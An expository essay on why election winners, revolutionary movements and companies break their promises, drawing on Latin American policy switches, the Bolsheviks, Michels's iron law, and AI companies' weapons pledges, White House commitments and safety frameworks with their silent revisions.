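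Some reversals were dramatic. Alberto Fujimori of Peru campaigned against a sudden price "shock", but ten days after taking office he imposed the largest price adjustment in recent memory. Carlos Menem of Argentina hinted at suspending payments on the foreign debt, then sent to Washington as his chief debt negotiator a former opponent who had wanted to repay it in full. Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela promised everyone a wage increase, but once in office he assured business leaders that there would not be one.

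Left-wing candidates won 27 of the 44 elections between 1982 and 1995 that Stokes covered, and 16 of the 27 switched to right-wing policies, according to *A right-to-left policy switch?* (Cunha Filho, Coelho and Pérez Flores, 2013). The political scientist Daniela Campello later extended the data to 89 elections between 1978 and 2006, and found 20 switches among 32 left-wing winners. Her data includes Stokes's, so it is not a separate test. In both sets, about six in ten left-wing winners switched, which is far worse than the pledge counts would suggest. As a share of all 44 elections in Stokes's data, though, the figure is a little over a third. Switches from right to left were so rare that Cunha Filho and colleagues wrote their article about the first documented case, Manuel Zelaya of Honduras.

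These presidents may have deceived voters, or they may have sincerely changed their minds after seeing the state of the economy. *Mandates and Democracy* includes a model in which even a well-meaning candidate may have reason to deceive voters. Each candidate believes one policy is best for voters and decides whether to say so before the election. Voters aren't sure how policies will affect them, but can change their opinion when they see the results. A candidate who believes in an unpopular policy can therefore keep quiet about it before the election, win, carry it out, and hope voters approve by the next election.

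Stokes compared this with qualitative evidence from the campaigns and a statistical analysis across countries. She concluded that both kinds of evidence suggest politicians hid their intentions because they feared losing (reprinted on the blog Equality by Lot, 2014). This counts against the idea that the winners changed their minds after learning something new, since they would then have had nothing to hide during the campaign. The speed of Fujimori's reversal also suggests concealment, although a winner could change their mind in the weeks between the vote and the inauguration.

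Stokes's evidence doesn't show why presidents hid their plans. As she acknowledged, a president would have hidden an unpopular plan to get elected whether he wanted to help voters or enrich himself. She thought the well-meaning ones could still be good representatives. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell was harsher, arguing that voters in such countries were electing leaders who then did as they pleased. Jorge Domínguez was less worried, because voters could judge the liars at the next election. Stokes rejected both positions. She argued that a government may break its word for voters' benefit, but that it is hard to hold to account afterwards, and that misleading voters leaves them less able to choose well.

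Voters' reactions were mixed. In Venezuela and the Dominican Republic, they punished the party of the president who had switched policies at the next presidential election. Menem and Fujimori, who had campaigned especially hard against market reforms, were among the most popular politicians on the continent by the end of their first terms. Both rewrote their constitutions so they could run again, and both won. Domínguez concluded that voters had accepted the change of course. Peru is a poor example of accountability, however, because Fujimori had led a coup against his own congress in 1992, three years before his re-election. An incumbent can also regain support shortly before a vote by compensating people hurt by the reforms, a problem that *The Other Side of Neoliberalism* raises in discussing Stokes's work.

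### Why elections are a favourable case

A party that wins an election usually has to fight another one. The economist Anthony Downs argued that even a party in office therefore has a reason to be reliable, because it may one day be in opposition again, with little but its word to offer. Some evidence suggests that voters do punish unreliable parties. An audience cost is the support or trust that an actor loses because others see it break a public promise. Matthieß examined 69 elections in 14 countries and found that governing parties that kept more of their pledges tended to lose fewer votes. In an American survey experiment, Thomson and Schneider found that respondents punished politicians for breaking a clear promise even when they learned that international constraints had made it difficult to keep.

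A free press and rival parties help voters notice broken promises, and working courts protect the people who point them out. But courts do not usually enforce the promises. In a British case that Stokes describes, a mother sued Tony Blair's government over a campaign pledge to protect scholarships like her daughter's. The judge criticised the government's conduct but held that "pre-election pledges are irrelevant" in law.

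No comparable count has turned up for the platforms of revolutionary movements. The closest thing may be the Morsi Meter, which tracked 64 promises by Mohamed Morsi, who won Egypt's presidency in 2012 after the 2011 uprising. Urban and Feldman's *The Future of Promise Tracking* lists it among similar projects, but the list doesn't include how many promises the leaders kept. Morsi had also won an election, so even a full record of his promises would be weak evidence about a movement that took power by force. Individual cases such as Castro's can't be used to estimate a rate, because historians are more likely to write about a dramatic betrayal than about a dull promise that was kept.

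How well revolutionary movements keep their promises, compared with elected parties, probably depends on the type of promise. There is good reason to expect them to do worse, since they may never face another contest and often control the press and the courts soon after winning. But few others can block a victorious movement, and parties kept the most pledges when they governed alone. Such a movement may therefore be quite good at carrying out promised changes, such as redistributing land. Its promises to limit its own power are more at risk, because the same lack of opposition makes them easy to break. Election pledges are mostly promises of change, so the 59 per cent rate is a poor guide to promises of restraint.

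It is harder to say how reliably companies keep their promises. Many need repeat customers and new investors, which gives them some of the same reasons to be reliable as a party facing re-election. But there is no fixed date on which everyone who relied on a company's promises can vote its leaders out, and outsiders often depend on the company for information about what it has done. The percentage of promises kept can also mislead, because a company's founding platform may contain only a few promises, and the company could keep nine out of ten but break the one that made people trust it.

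## Why winners change course

A winner may drop a promise for at least six reasons: its supporters lose their power over it, it learns something new in office, it never meant the promise, the organisation starts to serve itself, rivals punish anyone who keeps the promise, or the people who made the promise leave. These reasons overlap, and winners will naturally give the most flattering one. The reason matters because a penalty that would deter a liar from breaking a promise would also deter someone who has honestly learned that the promise was a mistake.

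### Supporters lose their leverage

A winner can do without some of the supporters it once needed, but rarely without all of them. It has a reason to keep satisfying those who can still hurt it and to neglect the rest.

The Bolsheviks' treatment of Russia's Constituent Assembly fits this pattern. After the tsar fell in February 1917, liberals and socialists agreed that an elected assembly should settle the country's future. Siegelbaum, in *Constituent Assembly*, calls this one of the revolution's earliest and most popular demands. According to Cliff's *The Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly*, a Trotskyist defence of the Bolsheviks, Lenin insisted between April and October that only his party would call the Assembly without delay. The Bolsheviks seized power on 25 October by the old Russian calendar (7 November in the Western one). They ruled in the name of the workers' and soldiers'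 councils, whose Second All-Russian Congress promised in a proclamation, *Assumption of Soviet Power* (1917), to convene the Assembly "at the time appointed".

The Bolsheviks let the November election go ahead and lost it. The Socialist Revolutionaries, the peasants' party, took about half of the 42 million votes, and the Bolsheviks took 24 per cent. The Assembly met on 5 January 1918, several weeks late, and rejected a declaration endorsing the Bolsheviks' main decrees by 237 votes to 136. The next day Red Guards kept the delegates out. The Bolsheviks had kept most of their promise in a literal sense, since they had convened the Assembly.

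The best evidence about leverage is Lenin's (1919) explanation of how a party with a quarter of the votes could win. The Bolsheviks beat the Socialist Revolutionaries by 837,000 votes to 218,000 in Petrograd and Moscow, and by more than a million to 420,000 on the two army fronts nearest those cities. He called this an "overwhelming superiority of forces at the decisive point at the decisive moment". The peasants could outvote the Bolsheviks, but they were scattered across a huge country and had few armed men near the capital.

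If lost leverage is the cause, we would expect a winner to keep its promises to people who can still hurt it and break those it made to others. The Bolsheviks roughly fit this pattern. They quickly issued decrees on peace and land, which Siegelbaum notes made the Assembly matter less to many workers and soldiers. The peasants are a partial exception because they got land too, but Lenin still needed to win them over from the Socialist Revolutionaries, and giving them land was a smaller sacrifice for him than giving up the government.

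Lenin gave other reasons at the time. In *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1917) argued that the vote was out of date because the Socialist Revolutionaries had split after the parties drew up their lists of candidates. He added that most voters could not yet have understood the October revolution, and that a civil war had begun. The point about the lists has merit, and Cliff reports that the historian Oliver Radkey, who had little sympathy for the Bolsheviks, agreed with it. But the remedy for an outdated list is another election. Lenin did propose one, on condition that the Assembly first recognised Soviet power "unreservedly", which would have left voters unable to remove his government. He also argued that soviets were a higher form of democracy than any such assembly. By his own account, his party had been arguing this since the start of the 1917 revolution, so it can't have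 been a new realisation. Lenin (1918) still relied on a version of this argument in the draft decree that dissolved the Assembly.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Bolsheviks had lied. Straight after the uprising Lenin wanted to postpone the election, but his colleagues refused, partly because they had often attacked the previous government for delaying it. As late as 29 November the party's leaders were discussing how to expel the liberal delegates, and according to Cliff nobody suggested closing the Assembly down. Many of them probably meant to keep the promise while they expected to control the result.

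### New information, or a promise never meant

Opposition parties can't see all of the treasury's books or the intelligence reports, and nobody knows for certain what an untried policy will do. A party can therefore make a promise in good faith and discover in office that keeping it would hurt the people it was meant to help.

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 on a promise to revive the economy through public spending. His government raised the minimum wage and welfare benefits and nationalised banks and industrial companies. Inflation stayed high, the trade deficit grew, and France devalued the franc three times. In March 1983 Mitterrand turned to austerity. He had tried the policy for almost two years and it had hurt him politically, whereas Fujimori in Peru reversed course almost at once. Mitterrand's critics could also check the trade figures. When a leader sincerely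 changes his mind, there should be a specific fact like this that emerged after the promise and before the reversal. Even this case isn't a clear example, because France's troubles came partly from expanding while other rich countries were cutting back.

An insincere promiser makes a promise knowing that it is false or not intending to keep it. Proof is rare, but the Hungarian prime minister Ferenc Gyurcsány provided it in May 2006, a few weeks after leading his Socialist Party to re-election. He told a closed party meeting that they had lied about the economy day and night. A recording leaked that September, after his government had announced tax rises and spending cuts. Gyurcsány had been prime minister since 2004, so he could hardly claim to have just discovered the state of the public finances.

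Without a recording, outsiders have to look for preparations made before the win that make no sense if the promiser meant to keep its word. A very fast reversal like Fujimori's is also suspicious. Another sign is how the promiser responded when asked to accept a penalty for breaking the promise. An insincere promiser nearly always has to refuse, though a sincere one may also have good reasons to.

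### The organisation outgrows its aims

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German sociologist Robert Michels argued that large organisations drift away from their aims even when nobody set out to deceive. He had been active in Germany's Social Democratic Party, and he chose socialist parties as his main evidence because they were the most committed to democracy. He reasoned that if a few leaders came to control even these parties, the same would happen in any organisation.

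Michels argued that a party with hundreds of thousands of members can't take its decisions in a mass meeting, so it hires full-time officials. They learn to negotiate, draft motions and run newspapers, and soon know far more about the party's business than the members, most of whom are content to let them run it. Many of the officials are former manual workers who now depend on the party for their income and standing, and don't want to return to the factory. They become cautious about anything that might lead the state to ban the party or seize its funds. They come to treat the organisation as an end in itself, although its members built it as a means to socialism. Michels summed up the argument as "who says organization, says oligarchy", and called it an iron law.

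Three years later, the German party seemed to prove Michels right. It had joined other socialist parties in pledging to resist a European war, but on 4 August 1914 its members of parliament voted to fund the war. By then the party had about a million members, along with newspapers and property that the government could have confiscated, and some of its leaders feared it would. But many ordinary members believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, so the leaders may have been following their supporters. Michels's explanation would be stronger if the members had still wanted the party to keep its pledge and the leaders had broken it to protect the organisation.

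The best-known counter-example is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union. Its two organised parties competed in regular elections and repeatedly replaced each other in office. For *Union Democracy* (1956), the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman interviewed several hundred printers in New York to find out why the union had not followed the usual pattern.

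They traced the difference to the printers' working lives. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs and sports leagues that the union's leaders didn't run, so members could talk politics and learn to organise without the leaders' help. Local branches were strong enough to support an opposition. Union officers earned little more than skilled printers, and one who lost an election could go back to the print shop without losing much income or status. Because of each of these conditions, a step in Michels's argument didn't hold for the printers' union.

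*Union Democracy* therefore shows that Michels's law is a tendency that certain conditions can hold off, though Lipset and his colleagues thought those conditions were rare. They studied whether members could remove their leaders, which is related to whether leaders keep their promises but isn't the same thing.

### Does power change the person?

Michels also believed that holding power changed leaders' psychology. Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the modern version of this idea in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They suggested that having power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint, while lacking it makes them more alert to threats and to what others think. If they are right, gaining power may change a leader's inclinations between making a promise and having to keep it.

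Many of the experiments behind this idea use a writing exercise. Adam Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Joe Magee (2003) asked some students to describe a time when they had power over someone, and others to describe a time when someone had power over them. The students then sat near an annoying fan. About 69 per cent of those who had recalled having power moved it or switched it off, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The standardised difference is roughly 0.6, which psychologists would call medium-sized.

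In 2006 Galinsky and other colleagues used a similar exercise on 57 students, then asked them to draw an E on their foreheads. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the other group, a standardised difference of about 0.7. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. But when the Many Labs 3 project (2016) repeated the experiment at about 20 sites with more than 2,000 participants, it found almost no difference.

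A 2010 experiment with 42 people suggested that "power posing", or holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes, changed hormone levels and made people take more risks. A repeat with 200 people in 2015 found neither effect. Holding a posture and doing a writing exercise are both very different from having actual power, which may be why their effects are hard to replicate.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) studied something closer to real power by giving people control over other participants' money. Leaders could choose payments that enriched themselves but left the group worse off overall. In the first of two studies, which had 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Participants who scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't keep them from choosing such payments as the game went on. However,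 more power in such a game also brings more opportunities to profit, so the results could have occurred without any change of character. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

No one in these experiments made a promise, gained power and then decided whether to keep it. The experiments therefore give very little reason to think that leaders break promises because power changes them. Such a change may help explain why some leaders feel so comfortable breaking their word, but even a leader whom power hasn't changed has enough reason to break a promise if the gain from doing so has risen and the chance of punishment has fallen.

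### Rivals and successors

Keeping some promises puts people at a disadvantage to their competitors. A company that refuses certain work may lose it to a rival, and the work gets done anyway. This can put pressure on people to break a promise even if they made it honestly, their supporters are loyal, and their view of the facts hasn't changed.

In February 2026, the Pentagon excluded the American AI company Anthropic from a deal because the company demanded contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Anthropic sued. OpenAI, xAI and then Google obtained contracts for classified work. The company kept its limits in this case, but anyone deciding whether to make a similar promise could see that Anthropic had lost the deal.

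A promiser that dropped its promise because of competition should welcome a rule that binds everyone and offer to restore the promise once its rivals accept the same terms. If it is only using its rivals as an excuse, it will probably oppose such a rule or lose interest when the rule becomes likely.

Promises can also outlast the people who made them, leaving others to keep or break them. Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging service WhatsApp on a promise not to carry advertising, and sold it to Facebook in 2014. Acton left in 2017 after disagreeing with the new owner about how to make money from the service, and Koum left the following year. In June 2025 Facebook, by then called Meta, announced advertisements in a separate tab of the app.

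If succession causes a change of course, the change should come after new owners or leaders take over, when little else has altered, and the founders should object to it. But a departure can come before the change without being its main cause. Acton left because the new policy was already on its way, so his departure was partly a result of the change. The sale mattered more, because it gave the buyer the power to amend the promise while both founders were still in their jobs.

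### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons shows how hard these causes are to separate, even when the old and new texts are both public. The promise followed a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles.

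In these, Google named four kinds of application that it would "not design or deploy". One was weapons, along with anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so. Another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose went against international law and human rights. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, and that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

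On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles and removed the list. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with user goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the update, Google promised to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". A weapon could pass that test, whereas the 2018 list had ruled weapons out whatever their benefits. Although Google announced the update openly, the post didn't mention the list it had removed.

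Google gave several reasons for the change. AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and international bodies had published common standards since 2018. Google also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It believed that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google (2026) later said the change reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

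Critics saw a broken promise. The privacy advocacy group EPIC complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced a clear limit and would let Google pursue military and surveillance work. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). The critics' best argument is that a promise of restraint is only worth having if it holds when breaking it becomes profitable. The best argument for Google is that an elected government is more accountable than a company for decisions about defence, and that a democracy gains nothing if its most capable developers stay out of defence work while its adversaries' developers take part.

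Several of the six causes fit Google's decision. Google's own explanation is new information, and AI did change between 2018 and 2025. But it isn't obvious why general-purpose technology should require Google to drop its weapons pledge. The 2018 wording depended on a technology's "principal purpose", so it arguably already allowed Google to sell a general model that soldiers also used, and the same document discussed technologies with multiple uses. If the old wording had become unworkable, Google could have rewritten the item on weapons and explained the difficulty, rather than removing the whole list.

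Employees' loss of leverage is another possible explanation. Staff pressure had produced the promise, but by 2026 similar pressure achieved much less. In April of that year, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" on the same day that more than 600 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse. This protest is limited evidence for the explanation, however, because it was much smaller than the one in 2018, which drew roughly 4,000 signatures according to IBTimes UK, and it came more than a year after Google dropped the promise. Staff objections may still have had some influence inside the company. The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* describes records showing that Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop autonomous drone swarms after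 an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

Competition is the other strong candidate explanation. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, a year before Google acted. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) suggests that by 2026 Google probably felt it couldn't risk missing a major contract that its rivals had accepted. But the competition Google described in its own post was between countries. A company can believe that democracies must stay ahead and still want its domestic rivals to accept the same limits on weapons, but the post didn't propose such shared limits.

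Insincerity looks less likely, because Google gave up the Maven contract and left the promise in place for more than six years. Still, The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) complained about "wiggle room" the day after Google published the original principles. A change of leader explains little, because Pichai announced the promise in 2018 and still ran the company in 2025. The organisation shows some sign of change, since Google now has a public-sector division that sells to governments. That division may have pushed for the new principles or only benefited from them.

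Google also disputes how much has changed. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the classified agreement gave the Pentagon access to commercial models and involved no custom work, and that Google still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The contract contains similar wording but denies Google any right to veto lawful government decisions, and a lawyer quoted by The Decoder thought the restrictions had no legal force. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned over the deal, is also unconvinced. In a heading in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, as insisting that the principles "haven't changed".

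The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of competition and employees' reduced power. We can't tell from the public evidence how much each contributed, because both were already present in February 2025 and pushed in the same direction. Internal records of what managers discussed before the change might settle this, as might Google's response if its main rivals offered to accept the 2018 list.

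### Which causes a commitment device can address

A commitment device works well when supporters lose their leverage. If a court or an independent trustee can impose the penalty, enforcement doesn't depend on the original supporters staying strong. Supporters have to secure the device before the victory, while they can still insist on it. The device can also attach the obligation to the office or the company, so that a new chief executive inherits it.

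A large forfeit for breaking a promise gives an insincere promiser a stronger reason to keep it. It may also expose them earlier, because someone who plans to cheat has more reason to refuse the forfeit than someone who plans to comply. Competitive pressure is harder to address. If only one company faces a penalty, it must choose between paying it and losing business to its rivals. The penalty needs to apply to the rivals too, or to apply to each company only while the others comply.

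Organisational drift is hard to guard against because the officials who administer a safeguard may be the ones whose priorities have changed. The example of the printers' union suggests that spreading power early among people who don't depend on the leaders can help.

Promises need to allow for new information. A commitment strict enough to stop a leader from cheating would also have forced Mitterrand to continue a failing policy. The person making a promise can say in advance what kind of finding would justify changing it, publish that finding when it arrives, and leave the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the change. In its 2018 AI principles, Google said it was willing to adapt but set out no such procedure, so it decided for itself when it had learned enough to make a change it stood to gain from.

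## Publishing the promise in writing

Google's 2018 list of work it would not do was on a public website, so when the company removed the list, anyone could compare the old text with the new. If Google had made the promise only in a meeting with the employees who opposed Project Maven, the two sides would first have had to argue about what it had said. Publishing a promise is easy at the time, which may be why so many AI developers have done it.

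### How a written text binds

Writing a promise down fixes its terms. To change them, the promiser has to issue a new text, which outsiders can compare with the old one. An employee, a journalist or a rival who sees what the promiser is doing can also check it against the wording without asking anyone's permission. Those who notice a breach may then impose an audience cost by no longer trusting, funding or working for the promiser.

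People can check whether a written promise has been kept only if the text is precise and they can see the conduct it covers. Even when a breach is obvious, the promise-maker loses little if the people who object can't withhold anything the promise-maker needs.

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of audience costs in work on how governments convince foreign rivals that they mean what they say. In a 1997 article he distinguished two ways to do this. A leader who ties her hands does something that will hurt her later if she backs down, such as making a public threat. A leader who sinks costs spends money now, for example by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever she does next.

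The difference matters when the time comes to keep the promise. Suppose keeping it would cost a company 30. If the company spent 20 at the start to prove it was serious, that money is already gone, and breaking the promise still saves 30. If it instead published the promise, and breaking it would lose the company 20 in trust, breaking it saves only 10. The temptation is smaller, but removing it would take an audience cost above 30. Sinking costs can instead show sincerity, because a company that never meant to keep its word would be reluctant to spend the 20.

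In Fearon's model, leaders can show commitment by tying their hands, so that they would be penalized for backing down, or by sinking costs, which means spending money up front. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though being able to do so raises the risk of war, and they never bluff with either signal. Real promisers seem less reliable, and they can write promises that look binding but that they could break with little penalty.

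### Do audiences punish broken promises?

Michael Tomz tested part of the theory in a survey experiment published in 2007, with 1,127 American adults. He described a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some respondents read that the US president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. The United States stayed out in both stories, but 33 per cent disapproved of the president who had said it would and 49 per cent disapproved of the one who had made an empty threat, an audience cost of 16 points.

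Tomz found that backing down drew more added disapproval when the president had gone further first, and that politically active people reacted most strongly. This is moderately encouraging for anyone relying on publication, because the people most likely to read a company's policy document are also an active minority. But a third of respondents disapproved even when the president had broken no promise, so most of the disapproval of the empty threat may have been for leaving the victim undefended.

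In a 2011 article subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound", Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard objected that this mechanism hardly ever appears outside surveys, having found very little sign of it in international crises since 1945. Leaders mostly avoided threats clear enough to commit them, and the public cared more about whether a policy was right than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Tomz's respondents read about a clear threat and its abandonment within a minute or two, whereas a real public has to notice the mismatch for itself, usually while the leader is arguing that there isn't one.

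Those reasons can work. In another survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported in 2012 that a president who backed down lost much less support if he said new information had changed his mind.

Neither side of this debate studied companies, but Snyder and Borghard's objections probably apply to them too. A company that fears being trapped can word its promises vaguely, and customers who like a product may not care whether its maker kept to a policy they never read.

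### Agreements between coalition partners

Parties that govern together often publish a long coalition agreement setting out what they will do, which includes only some of their election pledges. Robert Thomson studied Dutch governments from 1986 to 1998 and found that they were more likely to act on a pledge if the coalition agreement supported it.

Some of this difference would exist even if nothing were written down, because partners put into the agreement what they already agree on and think they can deliver. Nobody can assign pledges to agreements at random to measure how much. The most attentive reader of a coalition agreement is also the other party, which sits in the cabinet, knows whether ministers are carrying it out, and can bring the government down if they don't. The Dutch evidence therefore supports written promises to a partner who can see whether they are being kept and can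 punish a failure to keep them. Readers of an AI company's policy usually can't do either.

### Promises that outsiders could not check

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to dedicate to this work, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date. Computing power is the scarcest resource in AI research, so handing it over would have been a clear case of sinking costs. Announcing it only tied OpenAI's hands, and only loosely, because the company had not published how much computing power it had, how much the team would receive each year, or which work would count.

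The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, then reported that the team had never received anything like its 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, "as we said last july".

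OpenAI's original promise was not quite the same. The new version is more generous because it isn't limited to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which soon became a small part of its total. But it is also looser, because "safety efforts" covers far more than the original problem. In OpenAI's defence, the four years run until July 2027, and useful safety research can happen outside one team. Its critics can answer that if OpenAI had kept the promise, it could easily publish the figures. Without them, outsiders had only a former employee's complaint and the chief executive's assurance to go on.

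The same month, seven AI companies made a broader set of written promises to the White House, and nine more joined by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting their limitations and protecting their weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024.

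The average score was about half (53 per cent in the abridged conference version). OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies developing the most advanced AI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

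The study measures disclosure rather than conduct, so that last figure doesn't mean that 11 companies left their models unguarded. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if the company itself had published evidence, and ignored news reports and leaks. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication, and a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. A few of the companies that scored zero mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. Apart from such disclosures, the White House had set up no way to find out what companies did. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior, because the company might have been doing everything on the list before it signed.

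### What a safety framework contains

Safety frameworks are longer and more specific. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework that December. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve have done so.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sets out what a safety framework should cover. The company first names the dangers it is looking for and explains how a model could cause them. Most of the twelve companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Meta goes further than most by describing particular scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help.

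The company then says how much risk it will accept and turns this into pairs of thresholds. One is a level of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other is a level of protection. The core of the promise is that if the model crosses the first, the protections must reach the second, and if they can't, the company should stop developing or releasing the model until they can. A framework also needs to describe the protections, such as guarding the weights against theft and blocking dangerous requests, and to name the people who decide whether the company has met its conditions.

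Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Although this is a demanding standard for a young industry, some of the shortfall came from what companies chose to promise, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

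The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outsider would need to catch a breach. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words like "severe" and "acceptable" can't be measured. Most frameworks also left the decision to pause open, with phrases such as "may consider". Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had written that it "will" update its safety case, the argument and evidence that a model is safe enough, using its own tests and revised models of the threat. In the next version it wrote that it "may" do so if it thought this necessary, a promise nobody could show it had broken. Snyder and Borghard described the same behaviour in political leaders. There is a reasonable case for vague wording, though, because researchers are still learning which tests and protections work, and a company that commits itself to a bad test may meet the letter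 of its policy while missing a real danger.

Strict wording can also be easy to adopt when a company is unlikely to have to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues counted as leading in capability. G42, an Emirati company that SaferAI had helped with its framework, came third overall. Companies with less capable models may be less likely to reach the thresholds they write down, much like parties that make promises without expecting to govern.

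A good framework doesn't guarantee good conduct either. xAI had committed to sharing its safety test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's 20, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do, gave Meta 5 per cent and DeepMind 20.

### Counting silent revisions

Companies revise their frameworks, and readers who rely on the announcement of a new version may not learn what has changed. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much they would miss. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve companies' frameworks and each company's own account of its changes. Seven companies had published more than one version, and he traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

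A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, while renumbering a section was not. Zhu then asked what someone who read only the company's account would know. A change was announced if they would learn that this commitment had moved and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

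strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes and announces 8 of them fully, 6 partly and 6 not at all. The strict rate counts both the partly announced and the unannounced changes, which gives 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the unannounced ones, which gives 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent.

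The real figures are close to those in this example. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates exclude it and cover eight pairs of versions from six other companies. Of the 392 material changes in those pairs, 64 per cent were silent on the strict measure and 30 per cent on the lenient one.

OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its framework left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this. Microsoft announced that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, but didn't say that it had moved from every six months to every twelve. Meta, by contrast, plainly announced that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that crossed its high-risk threshold. But Meta had also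 once replaced a file without giving it a new version number, and after that change its framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available.

Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, which are copies of the text with every edit marked. It has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic explained that decision in more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were still silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Even a long explanation of the main change can leave out others. Zhu argues that companies should have to list every material change and its direction, which neither California nor the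 European Union requires.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, more than half of which came from Meta and Anthropic. Counting these as changes lowers the share to just under half. The frameworks were losing old promises while gaining new ones, and whether they became weaker overall depends on how much each promise mattered, which Zhu did not assess.

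On the strict measure, which counts a change as silent if it was left out or mentioned only in general terms, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations. People who write a list of changes may record what they set out to do and overlook the rest, but that should affect strengthenings just as often. Or organisations may prefer to describe what they have added. The difference seems to lie mostly in vague mentions. Companies left out weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, at 33 and 30 per cent, but they mentioned 37 per cent of weakenings only in general terms, against 22 per cent of strengthenings. That could be tact or evasion, and Zhu does not infer a motive.

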